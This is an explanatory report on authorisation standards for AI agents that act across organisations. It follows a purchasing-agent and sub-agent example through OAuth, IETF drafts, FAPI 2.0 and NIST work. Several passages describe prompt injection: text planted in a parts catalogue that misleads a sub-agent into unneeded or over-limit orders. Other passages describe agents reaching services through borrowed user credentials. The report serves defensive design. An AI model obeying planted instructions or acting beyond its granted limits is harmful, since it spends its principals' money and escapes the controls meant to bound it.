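# Authorisation standards for AI agents that act across organisations

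## Who gives an AI agent permission, and who has to check it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal. Many of those steps are requests to services that other organisations run, and each service has to decide whether to allow the request. An authorisation standard is an agreed way of making that decision.

Suppose Dana, a buyer at a manufacturer, lets a purchasing agent order parts from a supplier for seven days, at up to €5,000 per order and €20,000 in total. The agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent that another company runs. The sub-agent may order one part number, for one hour, at up to €1,200 per order and €10,000 in total. A few minutes later, the supplier's ordering system receives an order from the sub-agent. The supplier has never dealt with the company that runs the sub-agent, and must decide whether to accept the order.

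Dana is the principal, the person or accountable body for whom an agent acts. The manufacturer is the originating organisation because the permission starts under its authority. The supplier is the relying party because it receives the request and decides whether to honour it. Dana gave the purchasing agent a grant, which is a stated permission with limits on action, resource, amount and time. The purchasing agent then made a narrower grant to the sub-agent. The two grants form a delegation chain from Dana to the sub-agent that sends the order.

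| | Dana to the purchasing agent | Purchasing agent to the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Order from the supplier | Order from the supplier |
| Resource | Parts | One part number |
| Per order | Up to €5,000 | Up to €1,200 |
| In total | Up to €20,000 | Up to €10,000 |
| Time | Seven days | One hour |

If Dana had only typed these limits into the agent's instructions, they would have been weak protection. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Position*, a paper arguing for verifiable delegation to agents, using the example of an agent that buys a flight. A user who pastes card details into the prompt and asks the agent to keep to a budget is relying on the model to behave as expected and resist attack. A booking service that holds the card securely and has the spending limit on record can enforce that limit whatever the model does. Similarly, Dana's €5,000 limit protects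 the manufacturer from the agent's mistakes only if something outside the agent will reject orders above it.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from engineers at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, a service first authenticates the agent and then decides whether to allow its request. Even if the sub-agent proves which company runs it, the supplier still does not know whether the manufacturer will pay for the parts.

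South and colleagues imagine a service that doesn't distinguish an agent from the person it acts for. An agent logs in to a telemedicine portal for a physician, using basic credentials that carry no information about the agent's limits. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it access to every patient record, including a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician may act on that diagnosis.

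The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, wants services to start by asking for proof that a request is authorised, rather than asking who is making it. This suits Dana's case fairly well, because the supplier has little interest in the sub-agent itself. But the supplier still has to identify whose authority the proof rests on, because a grant from a nonexistent manufacturer is worthless.

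Many agents cannot yet prove their identity. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, cites figures in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed secret string that works for whoever sends it, so a relying party that receives a shared key cannot tell which agent sent it.

### How OAuth carries a permission

Web services already handle a simpler version of Dana's problem with OAuth, a protocol that lets one service act for a user at another. Flanagan (2026) points out in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that anyone who has let an app read a calendar kept elsewhere, without giving the app a password, has very likely used OAuth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains the protocol. The group's charter,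 the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), gives the example of a photo-sharing site user who wants a separate printing site to print some private pictures.

The printing site first registers with the photo site's authorisation server, the component that issues permissions. When the user asks for prints, the server prompts the user to approve sharing the pictures with the printing site. If the user agrees, the server issues an access token, a piece of data that stands for the permission. The printing site sends the token with its request to the photo site, which checks the token and releases the pictures. The printing site never receives the user's password or control of the whole account.

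A token's scopes are short labels for what it permits, such as "read photos". Many tokens also carry a digital signature. The issuer computes the signature from the token's contents with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes even one character of the contents, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows whose key signed the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the current holder obtained it honestly.

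That last gap matters because many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan likens to cash because anyone who has one, including a thief, can use it. The remedy is to tie the token to a cryptographic key that the rightful software controls, and to make the software prove with each request that it has the key. Engineers call this proof of possession. OAuth already supports it, but many services do not require it.

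### What is different about an agent

The printing site does a job that its developers defined in advance, so a developer can read its code and list the kinds of request it will make. An agent works in a loop, which Kasselman and colleagues describe. The agent sends the language model what it knows so far, and the model's output determines which tool or service to call. The agent makes the call, adds the result to what it knows, and repeats the process until the model or the agent's own logic ends the task. Nobody can list the purchasing agent's requests in advance, because each one depends on the result of the one before. Dana is therefore setting limits on orders before anyone knows what they will be, and a plain scope such as "place orders" is too coarse because it includes no amount or running total.

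Agents also delegate work to other agents. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles a single step of delegation well but has no way to chain several. In practice, sub-agents may use the credentials of the agent that launched them. The IETF minutes of a July 2026 meeting record a talk by Karthik Rampalli of Glyphzero about this practice, which makes every request look to the relying party as if the top agent had sent it. If Dana's sub-agent did this, the supplier would see only the purchasing agent and its €5,000 limit, and could not enforce the sub-agent's tighter limits of €1,200 and one hour.

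OAuth developed in what the blog post *OAuth for Open World Ecosystems* calls a closed world, where developers read the documentation, registered their software and knew before launch which server would issue their tokens. An agent, however, may come across a tool while it is running, with nothing arranged in advance. When it calls the tool and is refused, it has to find out which authorisation server protects the tool and what permission to request. A recent RFC, one of the IETF's published documents, covers this step: the refusal can now point to a file with that information.

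Deciding whether to trust unknown software is harder. An earlier OAuth extension let such software register itself automatically, but did not stop a malicious program from registering under a well-known brand's name. A newer proposal has the software's owner publish its details on the owner's own web domain. This proves control of the domain but little else, according to the blog post. A look-alike domain also passes the test, and a server must still decide whether to trust the domain's owner.

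Dana's case also differs from the photo example in where the permission comes from. The photo site checked a token that its own authorisation server had issued, but the supplier has to check a permission that began at the manufacturer and passed through a third company.

Specialists disagree about whether OAuth can be adapted to AI agents. The charter that the IETF approved in June 2026 commits the OAuth group to new mechanisms for agents, including those that act "across multiple administrative domains". Kasselman and colleagues likewise want to combine existing standards and extend them where they fall short. But Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 specification, said that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Hardt is promoting an alternative protocol, which had three deployments at the time. At the same meeting, Pieter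 Kasselman suggested that both views might be right on different timescales, with patches to existing systems now and replacement infrastructure that could take nearly a decade.

### How much weight a document carries

Much of this work exists only as drafts, which readers from outside the field easily mistake for standards. The IETF's lowest level of document is the individual Internet-Draft. Anyone may post one, it lapses after six months unless the author renews it, and it carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. At the June 2026 meeting, George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, which he had collected using the AI model Claude. He asked how many of them were in real use and how many were AI-generated. A chair of the group replied that the group's existing documents would take priority over all of them.

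A working-group draft is a text that a group has agreed to take over and work on, though the group may still rewrite every line. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues began as an individual draft. At the July 2026 meeting, the chairs of WIMSE, the IETF group that works on how running software proves its identity across systems, saw enough support to promise a formal call for adoption. By 9 September, the IETF's document tracker listed the draft as adopted and replaced by a new document, whose file name begins with "draft-ietf" instead of the authors' initials. A group can discuss a proposal without adopting it, and Flanagan warns readers not to take a proposal's appearance on a group's agenda as acceptance.

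The process ends with an RFC, a permanent document whose text does not change after publication. Its category still matters, because RFCs on the Standards Track and those marked Best Current Practice set out what implementers should do, while an Informational RFC may only describe a problem.

Software can support a standard before it is approved. Otsuka and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, a popular way of connecting agents to tools, already supports OAuth 2.1, a tidier and more secure version of OAuth. OAuth 2.1 was still a working-group draft when the IETF (2026) circulated milestones that scheduled it to go to the steering group for approval in December 2026.

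Industry bodies publish specifications under their own rules, and how much these matter depends on which companies and regulators require them. The OpenID Foundation's FAPI 2.0, a security profile of OAuth for financial services, requires proof of possession. *OAuth for Open World Ecosystems* treats FAPI 2.0 as the best evidence that such a requirement can work across a whole industry, but notes that no equivalent covers agents in general. The OpenID Foundation also has working-group drafts on agent authorisation, which are no more final than the IETF's.

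Government guidance can shape what public buyers and auditors ask for, but private suppliers must follow it only if a law or contract requires them to. There was little guidance on agent identity in April 2026, when Otsuka and colleagues published their survey. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had issued a concept paper with five areas of focus but no instructions for implementers, and an AI Agent Standards Initiative had started in February.

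### The Reece draft and its ten requirements

The fullest published list of what a standard for Dana's situation would have to achieve is on the lowest of these rungs. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) sets out the problem and ten requirements, and deliberately proposes no mechanism. Its sole author is Morgan Reece of TowerGuardian Consulting. Reece posted revision 00 with nine requirements on 22 June 2026 and added the tenth in revision 01 on 30 July. Revision 02, the latest, followed on 31 August after comments from several people on the WIMSE mailing list, and expires on 4 March 2027. The document is headed "WIMSE Working Group", but the group has not adopted it, and it was not among the proposals on the agenda of the July meeting. Reece intends it as an Informational document, so even publication as an RFC would not make it a standard.

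The first of the ten requirements is that the supplier must be able to verify that no grant in the chain exceeds the one before it (R1). It must be able to do this for an organisation with which it has no agreement about the interaction (R2), and without calling that organisation while the request waits (R3). The sender must prove possession of the right key (R4). The principal's identity must come through the chain unaltered (R5), and an order must go ahead only if the agent's grant and the principal's own entitlements both allow it (R6). The supplier must be able to authenticate news of withdrawn grants offline and refuse requests when that news is too old (R7). Everyone involved should keep tamper-evident records that fit together into one account (R8), and the scheme should work over formats and protocols already in use (R9). If a grant marks a class of action as needing approval, an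 accountable person must approve the particular action at the time (R10). R8 and R9 use "should", which in IETF documents allows justified exceptions; the other eight use "must". Among other things, Reece does not cover an agent's misuse of permission it properly holds or any access it has by another route.

*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compares two designs with the original nine requirements. This suggests that others find the list useful, but the evidence is modest because one of the two designs is Rampalli's own and the comparison is itself an individual draft.

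Reece has a stake in the list too. In revision 02, Reece reports an implementation that exercises all ten requirements but leaves the details to later documents, so for now the only evidence for it is Reece's own report. *Morgan Reece's Statement about IPR related to draft-reece-wimse-cross-org-delegation* (Reece, 2026), filed on the same day as revision 01, lists a pending US patent application, number 64/120007, for a method of authorising the actions of computational agents. The disclosure relates to section 5 of the draft, which is the list of requirements.

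The declared terms offer all implementers a royalty-free, reasonable and non-discriminatory licence, but only for patent claims they could not avoid infringing while building what the IETF specification requires. Since the draft requires no particular technology, it is hard to say at this stage which claims those would be. A company that plans to build on the list would do well to ask which claims are covered.

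## Deciding what the standard covers

To judge Reece's ten requirements, readers need to know what they protect and from whom. Whoever writes a standard can establish this in six steps: name the decision to protect, list the parties, describe the attackers and their powers, state the assumptions about the environment, set the required properties, and list what the standard leaves out. The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. A writer who begins with the properties may pick the ones that existing technology provides.

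### The six steps applied to Dana's order

In Dana's case, the supplier's ordering system has to decide whether to accept the sub-agent's order. This could mean deciding whether the permission that came with the order allows it, or whether the manufacturer really wants the parts. Suppose the sub-agent orders the right part for €1,100, but the manufacturer already has a year's stock. The permission allows the order, and the supplier couldn't tell from any signature or expiry date that it is a mistake. An authorisation standard can protect the decision about permission, but an author who promises to cover what the manufacturer wants has to explain where the supplier would get that information.

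The parties are Dana, the manufacturer, the purchasing agent, the sub-agent, the company that runs the sub-agent, and the supplier. For each party, the author writes down what the others rely on it for. The supplier relies on the manufacturer to state what Dana may buy. The supplier should not have to trust the company that runs the sub-agent to state the sub-agent's limits, because that company might gain by widening them. The list should also include whoever gives the supplier the manufacturer's public key and tells it which grants have been withdrawn.

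Describing attackers by what they can do is better than listing known attacks, because such a list goes out of date. In Dana's case, one attacker can read the sub-agent's permission, perhaps in a log file. Another runs the sub-agent, holds a genuine grant and wants a larger one. An impostor can publish keys in the manufacturer's name. A stranger can attempt prompt injection just by putting text in a parts catalogue that the sub-agent will read.

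The author then writes down the standard's assumptions: private keys stay private, the supplier's clock is accurate enough to enforce a one-hour limit, the supplier starts with the manufacturer's genuine key, and the sub-agent has no other way to place an order, such as Dana's saved login. Any of these can be false, and a supplier is unlikely to check one that nobody has written down.

The required properties follow from the attackers' powers. Here they are beside Reece's list:

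| What an attacker can do | What the supplier needs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the sub-agent's permission | Proof that the sender controls the right key | R4 |
| Raise the sub-agent's limit to €6,000 | A check that no grant exceeds the one before it | R1 |
| Replace Dana's name with another buyer's | A check that the principal is unchanged | R5 |
| Use a grant after Dana withdraws it | Recent, authentic news of withdrawals | R7 |
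| Publish keys in the manufacturer's name | Evidence that the keys are the real manufacturer's | R2, in part |
| Plant instructions in a parts catalogue | Protection from a misled agent | Only limits on the damage (R6, R10) |

R2 helps only partly, because Reece requires that a supplier be able to obtain and use an unknown organisation's keys but accepts that no mechanism fully proves whose keys they are. R9, which covers fitting in with existing systems, doesn't defend against any attacker.

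Reece provides no attacker model, so readers have to infer the attackers from the requirements, as in this table. This makes it hard to tell whether the list is complete, because the requirements don't show which attackers Reece never considered.

The last step is to list the non-goals, the problems that the standard leaves to others.

### FAPI 2.0, a finished standard that names its attackers

In 2025, the OpenID Foundation published the attacker model for FAPI 2.0, its security profile for financial services, as a separate final specification. The model begins with three goals: an attacker must not be able to reach another user's resources, log in as another user, or trick a user into working with the attacker's account or resources.

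The model then defines attackers by their powers. A web attacker can run websites, send people links and take part as an ordinary user. One variant also runs an authorisation server. A network attacker can intercept, block and alter traffic, like someone operating a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, but cannot break encryption. Other attackers can see certain messages that should be private, such as the request a user's browser carries to the authorisation server. The foundation does not list individual attacks, because attackers may combine their powers in ways nobody has foreseen.

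It also explicitly assumes that encrypted connections are secure, the parties receive the right keys, users' devices and browsers are not compromised, and every system outside the attacker's control follows the protocol.

Goals and powers this precise can be analysed mathematically. Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart built a formal model of FAPI 2.0 and found several attacks. The working group changed the specifications in response.

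The FAPI model's assumption that every system outside the attacker's control follows the protocol is a problem for AI agents. An agent acting on planted text still signs its request with the right key and presents a genuine grant, so it counts as an honest participant in FAPI's terms even though it is doing what an attacker wants. Anyone who copied the FAPI model for Dana's case would leave out prompt injection without deciding to.

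### What an exclusion has to state

No standard can deal with every threat, but readers learn very little from "out of scope" alone. RFC 3552, the IETF's guidelines for writing about security, requires authors to state which attacks are out of scope and why. When several organisations share a standard, each exclusion needs to state the threat left out, the assumption this creates, and who must deal with the threat. Otherwise, readers may think the standard protects them from the threat, they cannot check whether the assumption is true of their own systems, and each organisation can suppose that another is dealing with the threat.

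For Dana's order, three exclusions might look like this:

| Threat left out | Assumption this creates | Who must deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes the sub-agent buy unneeded parts within its limits | The manufacturer can live with anything the grant allows | The manufacturer, by keeping grants small, and the company that runs the sub-agent |
| The sub-agent orders through Dana's saved login | The grant is its only way to order | The companies that run the agents, and the supplier |
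| Someone floods the supplier with long delegation chains to check | The supplier can handle the load | The supplier |

Reece's exclusions only partly meet this test. The draft does not cover whether an agent reasons correctly or whether it misuses permissions it legitimately holds, and gives prompt injection as the example. Reece identifies the threat clearly enough, but calls defence against it "complementary" and does not say who should provide it.

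Reece explains the exclusion of access by other routes much more fully. Reece assumes that an agent can take the action only by presenting the permission. To make that true, whoever runs the agent should give it no other credentials, and the service should reject ordinary credentials when an agent uses them, which it can do only if it can tell agents from people. Reece added all this in revision 02, after Barak Shelef and Songbo Bu raised the problem on the WIMSE mailing list. The two earlier versions relied on the assumption without stating it.

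### NIST's project and its 650 responses

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made almost the opposite choice about scope. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for an NCCoE project on agents, invited comments from February to April. It asked about identifying agents and delegating authority to them, and also which controls help to prevent prompt injection and which limit the harm once it has happened.

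But Booth and colleagues confined the first phase to uses inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. They left out external agents from untrusted sources. The project would therefore have covered Dana's purchasing agent within the manufacturer, including the risk that planted text misleads it. It would probably not have covered Reece's central case, in which the supplier receives an order from a company it has never dealt with.

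NIST received about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), which reports a conference talk by Ryan Galluzzo of NIST. After the comments, the centre decided early on to cover consumer uses as well as enterprise ones. Galluzzo also said respondents disagreed about whether standards should evolve from existing ones or break with them, and that more of them favoured evolution.

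The centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a published summary of the comments and invites further feedback without a fixed deadline. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

Some respondents wanted a much wider scope. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) argues that an agent should need a certificate of safe behaviour before anyone authorises it to act in sensitive settings. In Dana's case, the supplier would then check the sub-agent's safety record along with its grant. Whether an agent is safe is a separate question from what its grant permits, and somebody would have to decide what counts as safe behaviour and who may certify it. SpruceID, a vendor, compared prompt injection to presentation attacks on biometric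 systems, in which someone shows a sensor a fake. It also proposed that an agent needing more than its grants allow should have to ask a human approver or another authorised agent.

The comments also pointed out that agents can gain access by other routes. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based partly on the comments, describes people giving agents their passwords and running agents under their own user accounts. This is harder for consumer services to deal with, because they have little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. Adding consumer uses to the project therefore introduces a problem that Reece assumes does not arise.

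In October, NIST published ten design tenets that cover both settings. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), they address prompt injection by keeping what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, so that injected text cannot expand its permissions.

Many companies had asked for something similar in response to a separate NIST request about agent security. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike among those that wanted fixed rules enforced in at least one layer outside the model.

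In practice, NIST and Reece are closer than their scopes suggest, because both put the limits outside the model. If planted text led Dana's sub-agent to try to spend €3,000 on one order, a supplier following either approach would refuse. Neither approach would stop an order for €1,100 just because it was needless. But NIST includes prompt injection in its scope, so it is fair to ask whether its guide reduces the harm. NIST also accepts that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet.

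### The IETF vote on agent protocols

At the IETF, a proposal for a new group on agent communication, agentproto, ran into trouble over scope. The group would have designed a way for agents to keep track of a shared task across several participants and kinds of media, along with a framework to connect this to other groups' work. On 23 July 2026, a meeting in Vienna considered whether to form it. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), still a draft for the chairs to correct, give the results of several shows of hands:

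| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

So most people in the room wanted a group, but not with the proposed scope. It is unclear from the vote whether they thought the scope was too wide, too narrow or badly described. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proponents, warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete".

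Participants disagreed about how much the standard should cover. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of building blocks that would make the new part work. Stephen Farrell also favoured a smaller scope, partly because the authorisation information that agents would pass around is very complicated and nobody had shown that they could handle it safely. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding agents' behavioural security entirely, and argued that the protocol should at least carry audit signals that help applications detect misuse such as fake calls. This is a modest request, since a protocol can carry evidence of misuse without defining misuse.

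The proponents expected to leave authorisation to others. Suresh Krishnan said that the OAuth group would deal with what an agent may do and how to communicate the policy. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out a gap. The draft charter gave auditing as a reason for the work but left identity to WIMSE and OAuth, which deal with credentials for running software. These credentials expire, but an auditor may need to know much later who was responsible for the agent. Ihsanullah asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as missing or assume that someone else had it covered, and if so, who. Dana's supplier would also need to know who was responsible if it disputed an order a year after the sub-agent had shut down.

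The show of hands was not binding. The next steps listed in the IETF minutes are a new mailing list, further work on the scope and a call for changes to the charter text. Before the meeting, the group's IETF tracker page, *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*, said "Not chartered yet". An approved charter would appear on that page.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that agent identity also came up at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a session on tracing delegation and interaction. Splitting the work among groups can succeed. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium. But limited overlap doesn't prove that the groups together cover everything, and Ihsanullah's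 question is about the gaps between them.

### The World Bank and ITU assessment

The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, start from government services. In a webinar on 11 November 2026, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing infrastructure supports four checks before an agent acts. She rated it strong for authenticating the person who approves the action, partial for establishing on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak for proving that someone may represent a company. The fourth check, whether a specific action falls within the agent's authority, was still "to be built".

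These are one specialist's judgements about public services, and no published measurements support them. But they are consistent with Reece's view that no widely deployed mechanism lets an organisation independently check a whole chain of narrowed grants from another organisation.

The "weak" rating matters for Dana too. If the supplier cannot confirm that Dana is allowed to buy on the manufacturer's behalf, a valid chain of grants could begin with someone who had no right to start it. Some countries have partly solved this problem. Finland's Suomi.fi service, for example, lets online services check in real time whether someone may act for another person or an organisation.

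Eichholtzer also listed what every grant should record: the principal, who made the grant, who may act, the permitted acts and their limits, whether the parties must act jointly, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the holder may pass it on. Dana's grant to the purchasing agent would need to record that the agent may pass it on before the agent could involve a sub-agent.

The ITU's work extends further into behaviour than Reece's. William Zhang of the World Bank argued that identity checks and fixed limits cannot cover every situation, so someone has to monitor what agents do, both individually and in groups. According to Biometric Update, the ITU study group for security standards already has a work item on agent behaviour. A separate ITU focus group on trust and identity, which started in July 2026, is considering more work on how agents behave collectively. The focus group cannot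 issue binding standards, but it passes its reports to bodies that can. For now it is collecting one-page examples from governments, so its scope is still open.

### Requirements or a protocol

In R9, which is also a decision about scope, Reece asks that R1 to R8 work over the identity and messaging systems agents already use, without depending on a single new transport. This puts Reece in the evolutionary camp that Galluzzo described. Since the draft proposes no mechanism, the manufacturer could use OAuth tokens while another customer of the same supplier used something else.

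A standard that sets requirements but no format makes more work for testers. A tester can check an outcome by giving a product a chain in which the sub-agent's limit is €6,000, above the €5,000 in the grant before it, and seeing whether the product refuses the order. But first the tester has to learn how that product expresses a limit and build the faulty chain in its format, then do the same for the next product. If the product refuses the order, the cause might be the excessive limit or a mistake in the tester's translation. The tester still can't tell whether the manufacturer's product will work with the supplier's, since each could satisfy R1 in a format that the other cannot read.

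A specified protocol fixes the messages, their fields and the checks the recipient must make. A tester can send identical faulty messages to every product, compare the responses, and connect products from different vendors to see whether they work together. The tester learns whether each product follows the protocol, but the protocol itself may lack the property that matters. For example, OAuth's Token Exchange extension can record that one party acts for another, but according to Reece, it gives an arbitrary relying party no way to verify that permission narrowed at every step of a long chain. A product could pass every Token Exchange test and still leave Dana's supplier unable to check that narrowing.

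R9 is harder to test than the requirements it refers to. A developer can show that those requirements work over an existing system by building an implementation, but if the attempt fails, the fault may lie only with the developer. The human-approval requirement, R10, which R9 does not cover, is hard to test for the same reason. Revision 02 includes reports on two implementations of R10, EMILIA (reported by Iman Schrock) and OASNT (reported by Arun Thallapelly). Both meet much of R10, but neither carries the mark "this action needs approval" inside the chain of grants.

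Reece infers that current formats cannot express the mark. If so, designers would have to extend them to meet R10 in full. The inference is reasonable for EMILIA, where the obstacle is the mapping to an existing format. It is weaker for OASNT, which keeps the mark in the service's own policy and includes no attempt to put it in the chain.

The OpenID Foundation produced both requirements and a protocol for FAPI 2.0. One document sets out the goals and attackers, and another, the security profile, specifies the exact mechanisms, so vendors can test their products against it. Reece's list, with an attacker model added, could be the basis for similar profiles, perhaps starting with one for OAuth. Dana's supplier could then ask a vendor for test results against the OAuth profile, and ask whoever wrote it which of the ten requirements the profile meets.

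## Limiting permission as it passes from agent to agent

The supplier receives the sub-agent's order with the chain of grants behind it. Under four of Reece's requirements, the supplier must be able to work out from these whether the limits only narrowed along the way (R1), whether the sender holds the right key (R4), whether the order is still for Dana (R5), and whether Dana is entitled to place it (R6).

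### Checking that each grant is narrower

Under R1, the attenuation rule, each grant may narrow the one before it but never widen it. Without the rule, anyone who held a genuine grant could make a larger one. For example, a bug or planted text could lead the purchasing agent to pass on a limit of €6,000 per order when Dana allowed only €5,000.

To define the rule exactly, write A(g) for the set of actions that a grant g allows. A chain of grants g₁, g₂, …, gₙ obeys the rule if

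A(gᵢ) ⊆ A(gᵢ₋₁) for every i from 2 to n,

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". Each set then lies inside all the earlier ones, so the agent at the end can do nothing that the first grant ruled out. The supplier allows an action only if it belongs to the last set, A(gₙ).

No supplier could list every order in these sets. Instead, it compares the grants one limit at a time:

| Limit | What the supplier compares | Result |
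|---|---|---|
| Action | Both grants allow orders from this supplier | Pass |
| Resource | The part number is among the parts in Dana's grant | Pass |
| Per order | €1,200 is no more than €5,000 | Pass |
| In total | €10,000 is no more than €20,000 | Pass |
| Time | The hour falls within the seven days | Pass |

The time check is easy to get wrong. If the purchasing agent makes a one-hour grant with half an hour left of Dana's seven days, the grant fails because it runs past the end of that period, even though it is shorter than seven days.

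If the sub-agent places an order for €1,500, the supplier refuses it because the last grant allows only €1,200, even though the chain is valid and Dana's own grant would have allowed the order. If the sub-agent changes the €1,200 in its grant to €1,500, the signature no longer matches. If the purchasing agent signs a new grant for €6,000, the signature is valid, but the supplier rejects the grant because it exceeds Dana's €5,000 limit. The supplier needs to check both the signatures and the amounts, because a signature shows who made a grant but not whether they had the authority to grant that amount.

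Amounts are simple to compare, but other limits need agreed rules for comparison. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of agents, gives the example that permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records. A program cannot determine this unless someone has defined how the two permissions relate.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), an Internet-Draft written to meet R1, provides such definitions. A permission written `crm.*` covers `crm.read` but not `crmx.read`, which a comparison of only the first three letters would wrongly accept. If the earlier grant has a limit that the later one lacks, the check fails, because a missing limit means no limit. A service must refuse the action if it encounters a type of limit it does not recognise.

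Asor also includes in each grant a hash of the previous one, which is a short fingerprint of that grant's exact contents. Without the hash, a sub-agent whose €6,000 grant was invalid under Dana's grant could present it under another buyer's €50,000 grant, and it would pass the comparison.

### Valid grants that together exceed the total

Suppose the purchasing agent engages three sub-agents and lets each spend up to €10,000 in total. Each chain passes, because €10,000 is less than Dana's €20,000 limit. But together the sub-agents could spend €30,000, and a supplier that checked each chain separately would have no reason to refuse.

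None of these grants breaks the subset rule. Dana's grant allows any series of orders totalling €20,000 or less, which includes every series totalling €10,000 or less. But the rule applies to each sub-agent's grant separately and doesn't limit the combined total of all three. R1 has the same gap because it compares each grant only with the one before it, and none of Reece's other requirements deals with combined spending. Asor notes that the token format does not limit how many agents can share a parent grant, and leaves this to the infrastructure that issues grants.

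*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* states the missing condition that the combined totals of agents working at the same time must not exceed what their parent has left. One way to enforce this is to divide the money in advance. In *L3M* (2026), a system that runs trees of agents, a parent lends part of its budget to each child. The system refuses a loan larger than the parent has left, and returns a child's loan when the child finishes. Dana's €20,000 might be split into €6,000, €6,000 and €8,000. But one sub-agent can then run out while another has money it will never use.

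The alternative is a shared counter. *FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can extract, uses a single ledger to count the data extracted under all grants descended from the same original task. The supplier could do the same by keeping one total for Dana's grant and adding every sub-agent's orders to it. It would still keep a separate total for each sub-agent to enforce the €10,000 limits. *FactGate*'s prototype is less autonomous than Dana's agents because a person must approve every child grant.

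The supplier must check the counter and update it in a single step. Suppose the sub-agents have spent €19,000 of a €20,000 limit and two orders for €1,000 arrive together. If the supplier checks both before recording either, each appears to fit within the limit, but together they bring the total to €21,000. The security result in *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design in which infrastructure outside the agents tracks their budgets, assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out this limitation in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field.

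A subtler problem is that lost messages can let agents exceed a grant. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a grant for two paid actions, divided equally between workers A and B. B uses its action. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the software in charge treats A as failed and refunds A's share. B spends the refund, and then A's payment goes through. The workers have taken three paid actions on a grant for two, although each decision looked reasonable at the time.

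Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep the money reserved until there is authenticated evidence of what happened, so a timeout alone never releases it. If no evidence arrives, the system can write the money off but not spend it again. They prove that this keeps spending within the original budget, as long as every paid action goes through a gateway that enforces the rules. They tested it with model checking and with two database processes that they deliberately crashed, but not in a live deployment.

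The proof also assumes that the parties keeping the accounts are honest. In Dana's case, different companies could keep them, so the company that runs the sub-agents should not keep the counter. The supplier is a better choice because Dana's grant covers only one supplier, so that supplier sees every order made under it.

If the grant covered two suppliers, neither would see all the orders. Zhu and Wang show that when two parties lose contact, money they share cannot stay available to both without a risk of overspending. Each supplier would need its own share in advance, or both would have to check a shared counter as orders arrived. R3 requires that a supplier can decide without calling the manufacturer, so fixed shares fit Reece's list better, though they leave some money idle.

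Overspending is already a practical problem. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier project, *Token Budgets*, that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems. Its remedy was a budget object that software can hand over but not copy. This approach works within one program but not across several companies.

### Making a copied grant useless

R4 calls for proof of possession, so that a thief who copies the chain of grants cannot use it. The sender signs the request, and the supplier checks the signature against the holder's key listed in the last grant.

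The earlier grants need this protection too. The sub-agent sends the whole chain, including Dana's grant to the purchasing agent with its €5,000 limit, and making a narrower grant doesn't cancel the broader one. If Dana's grant were a bearer token, the sub-agent could leave out its own grant and present only Dana's. Asor therefore ties every grant in the chain to its holder's key.

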